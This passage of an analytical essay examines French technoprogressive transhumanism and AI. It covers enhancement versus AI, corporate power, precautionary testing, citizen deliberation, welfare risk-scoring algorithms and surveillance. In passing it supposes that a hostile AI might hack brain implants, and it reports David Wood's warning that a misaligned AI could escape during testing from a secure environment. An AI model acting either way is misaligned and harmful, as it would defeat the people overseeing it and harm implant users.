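The author is less fair to people who see little danger, saying they are often unfamiliar with AI safety research or reject it outright. Even if this is true, it explains their opinion without answering it. Leroux and Larivée, on the other side of the debate, make the same mistake when they attribute warnings about AI to commercial interest.

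The most original part of the essay is its case against enhancing people to keep up with AI, a surprising position for a transhumanist. Gazengel had listed such enhancement among his remedies for unemployment in 2014. One of the three versions the author considers is Laurent Alexandre's proposal to raise human abilities so that people can compete for jobs. The author replies that people would still lose, because AI needs no sleep and can copy itself instantly. The author adds that when farmers got tractors, society reorganised farm work rather than trying to fit people with giant wheels.

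Musk proposes merging people with AI through brain implants made by his company Neuralink. The author doubts that implants will spread before AI overtakes us, and points out that a hostile AI might hack them. Yudkowsky would like to make people intelligent enough to work out how to control AI, perhaps through gene therapy in adults, but he admits that this is unlikely to work in time.

The objection about timing is the strongest, and METR's findings further support it. Brain implants and gene therapies need years of human trials, while software can improve in months. The tractor comparison is weaker. Displaced farm workers could move to other jobs, but an AI that could do nearly all work would leave people few jobs to move to, so reorganising society would require another way to distribute income. The author also objects on principle that competition would pressure everyone to accept enhancement,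 whereas technoprogressives want each person to be free to refuse it.

The problem of timing also affects Roux's own hopes. In the lecture, he suggests that without biological improvement in our moral dispositions, nothing fundamental may ever change and revolutions may only repeat themselves. If strong AI arrives before that improvement, people will have to manage it with their present aggression and limited empathy. Roux does not say how they should do so, but he insists that enhancement must not replace education, law and political action.

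Longevity campaigners face a related choice. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Didier Coeurnelle* introduces the association's vice-president in an interview, *Life Extension and Existential Risks*, recorded at a longevity summit in Madrid. The two subjects conflict over AI. Someone who hopes that AI will defeat ageing has a reason to want it quickly, before more people die, but a person who might live for centuries also has more to lose if it goes wrong.

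The essay's author argues that no enhancement is likely to be ready soon enough to protect us, and concludes that people should stop trying to compete with AI and concentrate on alignment, which means making AI systems act in accordance with human values. But the author writes of "our values" without saying whose they are. An AI that carried out its owner's wishes would be under control in the technical sense, but everyone else might have no say in what it did.

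## Corporate power, surveillance and public control, from 2017 to 2026

Who owns an AI matters a great deal if it does what its owners want. Roux discussed ownership in his January 2017 lecture, though mostly of technology in general.

### The argument about GAFA

Roux says the libertarian outlook of the first transhumanists survives among the best-known people in Silicon Valley, especially the heads of Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. These firms had become the most valuable in the world and were building what earlier transhumanists had only imagined. His examples from AI and robotics include IBM's Watson, Google's DeepMind and Google's self-driving car.

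Roux names two convinced transhumanists with prominent positions in the technology industry: Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, a Facebook shareholder and an important supporter of Donald Trump. Neither man ran a GAFA company, so the examples show that such ideas were welcome near the top of the industry, but not that its companies were run according to them. The list of firms is also dated, since it leaves out OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic.

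Roux worries more broadly that powerful people get new technology first and use it to reinforce inequality. That worry doesn't depend on what any executive believes, because even a company run by sincere egalitarians would have to satisfy its investors and might charge prices that only the rich could pay.

He adds that the faltering social democracies are caught between the power of GAFA and the ambitions of China, which makes greater discrimination a real risk. He gives this one sentence and doesn't describe China's ambitions. Presumably he means that taxes, public services and labour law used to spread the benefits of technology, and that European states are losing the power to maintain them.

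Roux nevertheless does not ask for the technology to stop. He warns against rejecting its benefits along with its harms, and treats inequality as a political question that people should not confuse with transhumanism. If the inequality comes from society, banning one technology would leave it in place, and powerful people would use the next invention in the same way. A ban could also hurt the people he wants to protect. He considers physical and cognitive inequalities at birth an important cause of social inequality and hopes that biotechnology will reduce them, but he offers no similar argument for AI.

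IEET takes the same side on AI. In May 2026, it recommended an essay in which Holly Buck argues that the left should democratise AI instead of fighting data centre construction (IEET, 2026).

The weak point is Roux's assumption that other people can catch up. Later reforms can share out a technology that the powerful get first, but its first owners might be able to use it to prevent those reforms. In *Design commitments for trustworthy technoprogressive governance* (2026), published on his blog dw2, David Wood warns that new technologies could deprive much of the population of its economic leverage. He wants institutions to adapt before power moves irreversibly into fewer hands. If he is right, governments may have to slow AI down to leave time for reform.

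### Debate, precaution and testing

Roux says his association demands a democratic transhumanism, which requires the widest possible debate. He also accepts a precautionary principle if it is applied reasonably, because nobody can assume that a new technology is safe. He says companies should carry out far more risk studies before releasing innovative products than they did in 2017.

The testing rule covers innovations in general. Roux introduces it before a list of hopes that mostly concern the body, and he does not apply it to AI. The rule suits medicines well because they have a fixed composition and a stated use, whereas an AI model may have thousands of uses and its developer may change it after release. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* nevertheless demands that chatbots be tested before deployment, as drugs are.

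Because Roux's rule applies at the point of sale, it would miss some of the most serious cases. In his dw2 essay, Wood argues that a misaligned AI could escape during testing, even from a supposedly secure environment, so he wants clear evidence of safety at the design stage. The rule would also miss a system that a company or government built for its own use and never sold.

Testing would also do little about corporate power, Roux's main worry. An AI system could be accurate, secure and harmless to every user and still make its owner far more powerful. Competition law, taxation or public ownership might help, but he proposes none of them in the lecture.

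Roux's precautionary principle depends heavily on the word "reasonably". Wood is more exact. He wants caution to increase with the scale, irreversibility and uncertainty of the possible harm. By that standard, a film recommendation system needs very little caution and strong AI needs a great deal. He rejects both "move fast and break things" and a ban on anything uncertain.

### The Brussels update

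In November 2017, participants at TransVision in Brussels updated the Technoprogressive Declaration with more detail about the democracy they wanted. Wood reproduces the update on his blog, dw2. They hoped democracy would act on the community's best insights, "rather than the loudest and richest voices prevailing". They wanted voters to hold representatives to account periodically, so that politicians would think of all citizens and not only of an elite. They also wanted peaceful transfers of power, a free press, an independent judiciary and "adaptive and agile" regulation of technology.

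Roux and Coeurnelle's press release contains none of these clauses. Its one request to a named institution is that the World Health Organization include longevity in its programme for 2019–2023. The update itself doesn't mention AI companies, but its principles would make considerable demands on them:

- Representatives can answer for AI policy only if they understand the systems and can act. A developer would have to tell them what its models can do and obey the rules they make.
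- Journalists would need access to information about failures, and employees would need protection when they reported dangers.
- Courts would need records that explain how a system contributed to a decision, and the power to order its withdrawal.
- A regulator could keep its rules up to date only if developers reported major changes to their models.
- Developers would have to accept limits on the political influence that their money could buy.

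The participants don't say who decides which insights are best or how, or whether the public could refuse an AI system altogether. A developer's staff often know its technology better than anyone else, so people could easily mistake the richest side in a debate for the best informed.

"Agile", which the participants contrast with "heavyweight" regulation, is also ambiguous. An agile regulator might add new tests as quickly as it removed outdated ones, which would suit Roux, but a company could equally use the word to ask for fewer tests.

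Wood's dw2 essay fills some of these gaps. He expects companies and states to resist accountability, so he wants enforceable constraints, independent scrutiny and named institutions with the money and authority to act. These are his proposals, not the association's, and he admits that it is still far from clear who should govern.

### Public deliberation in France

French public bodies have tried something close to the debate Roux asked for. On 7 February 2025, shortly before an international AI summit, citizens and civil-society groups met at the Economic, Social and Environmental Council, an advisory assembly. The Conseil national du numérique's *IA : la voie citoyenne* is an edited transcript of the meeting.

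Speakers presented the results of a consultation with more than 11,000 people. Most of them were fairly favourable to AI in public services, even for medical diagnosis, but wanted humans to keep control of decisions. Rennes had chosen a smaller and slower method, creating a council of about thirty residents, selected by lot, in December 2021. The council heard from experts and studied AI in security and justice between July 2023 and February 2024. It produced a list of points to watch more than a set of recommendations.

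Selection by lot helps keep outspoken or wealthy people from dominating, because nobody can buy a seat or campaign for one. An open consultation is more likely to attract people who already have strong opinions. But participants in either could only advise.

Didier Minot, president of the association Changer de Cap, told the meeting that the software suspended benefit payments when a claimant's file lacked a piece of data, and that a technician might take weeks or months to decide the case. His association had collected accounts from people who received family and social benefits. The press covered the problem widely, but according to Minot the government did not change course. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to abolish the algorithm that assigns claimants a risk score and selects them for checks.

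In this case, the agencies of a European welfare state were using the system on their own citizens, which does not fit Roux's picture of social democracies under pressure from GAFA and China. The case also shows a limit of public debate, because campaigners still needed a court to try to stop the harm after publicity had made it known.

People also cannot debate systems they know nothing about. Soizic Pénicaud and Estelle Hary, who document the algorithms used by French public bodies, told the meeting that they had listed 72. Only 4% had a published internal evaluation. They argued that citizens must be able to contest or refuse public policies and the algorithms used to carry them out.

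The assembly had made more detailed proposals that January. In *Pour une intelligence artificielle au service de l’intérêt général*, its rapporteurs, Meyer and Tordeux Bitker (2025), call for regular, independent and public audits of AI by the European AI Office. They want authorities to use competition law against dominant firms and help smaller ones grow. They also want society to decide democratically how it uses digital technology, based on the social value and environmental impact of each use.

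The proposal on competition addresses the power of GAFA more directly than anything in Roux's lecture. The proposal on democratic choice comes closest to a public right of refusal, but the summary of the opinion does not describe a procedure for it. Governments are also free to ignore the assembly's advice.

### Surveillance

Roux is not known to have commented on AI surveillance. In the lecture he doesn't mention facial recognition or the mass collection of personal data, and his remark about China concerns power and discrimination.

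The association's closest statement is IEET's *Proactive Neuro-Rights*, which AFT-Technoprog contributed to a policy project sometime after October 2023. It covers drugs and devices that affect or record brain activity and does not mention AI. The association cites a Chilean lawsuit that accused Emotiv, a maker of brainwave devices, of unauthorised surveillance. But it considers protection against such abuse a passive defence, and mainly seeks a right for people to use neurotechnology for their own benefit.

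It proposes confidentiality of data, regular checks, independent evaluation and democratic control. It would also forbid anyone to make jobs or services conditional on using these technologies. The same reasoning that would stop an employer from requiring a headset that measures attention could also apply to AI software that analyses workers' faces or typing.

The association also relies on informed consent, which protects people less well against AI surveillance. People can choose whether to buy a headset, but they can't realistically avoid every street with a camera, and a parent who needs family benefits can hardly decline a risk score. Protecting them would take legal limits on companies and public authorities that apply whether or not anyone has consented.

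### Continuity or rupture

Pièces et main d'œuvre rejects the idea that democratic control could make transhumanism acceptable. In *Transhumanisme et cannibalisme* (2016), the group accuses transhumanists of presenting a radical project as a continuation of what people have always done. It quotes a 2013 article in which Roux called transhumanism more a continuity than a rupture, the next stage of a movement that began in the Renaissance or earlier.

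The group compares this to calling the car a mere successor to the ox cart, even though cars transformed the landscape and brought air pollution and wars over oil. It also accuses promoters of inconsistency for reassuring critics with talk of continuity while promising investors "disruption".

Cédric Mulet-Marquis, a secondary-school teacher, applies the objection to AI in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *À propos de l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). He says AI's defenders place it in a line of inventions that includes the wheel, printing and the computer. In his view, those inventions changed society profoundly, but none was an attempt to think in people's place. He distrusts moderates who promote "ethical" AI or ask for a moratorium, because they discuss how and when to introduce AI without asking whether people want it.

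This is a fair challenge to Roux. He wants a wide debate as a way to reach a democratic transhumanism, which partly settles the outcome in advance. An open debate would have to allow people to reject particular uses of AI, or even the whole project. But the group is no more open to debate than he is. It welcomed the decision of Primevère, an environmental fair, to cancel a talk by a spokesman for the association in 2016.

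In his 2017 lecture, Roux replies to critics in general that they confuse transhumanism with politics. He holds that the question of whether humans have a fixed essence is independent of any political interpretation. A socialist and a libertarian could therefore agree about human nature but disagree about who should own the technology.

Roux's distinction is a good answer to the group's claim that an egalitarian transhumanism is impossible. The group compares the idea to secular Islamism and anti-racist Nazism, which insults it without proving a contradiction. But the distinction does not answer the objection about continuity, which concerns the size of the change. Roux calls his transhumanism an extension of humanism, yet he calls the responsibility it brings new and enormous. Both descriptions can be right if people are pursuing old aims with new powers. In that case, the long history of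 tools is no reason to think the new powers are safe.

His distinction is also less useful for AI than for human enhancement. People can discuss whether humanity has an essence without considering companies such as Google, but deciding who should control a powerful AI, or whom its owners may monitor, requires discussing politics.

Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Ecologisme et transhumanisme* contains a better argument about power. The group says that left-wing transhumanists blame society's problems on a lack of empathy and ignore the interests of owners, politicians and administrators. This is a serious objection to Roux's hope of improving moral behaviour by biological means, because a more compassionate executive would still answer to shareholders. It is less fair to his criticism of GAFA, which already addresses interests and power.

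The group's own remedy is to fire Kurzweil and close Google, but it doesn't explain who would do this or how. It also insists that there can be no middle way. Yet Mulet-Marquis defends France's drink-driving limits and its ban on smoking in shared public places, which restrict dangerous behaviour without abolishing cars or tobacco. Such laws support Roux's belief that politics can control a technology without stopping it. They work because the state can ban something and punish people who break the ban, but Roux doesn't say who should have that power over AI.
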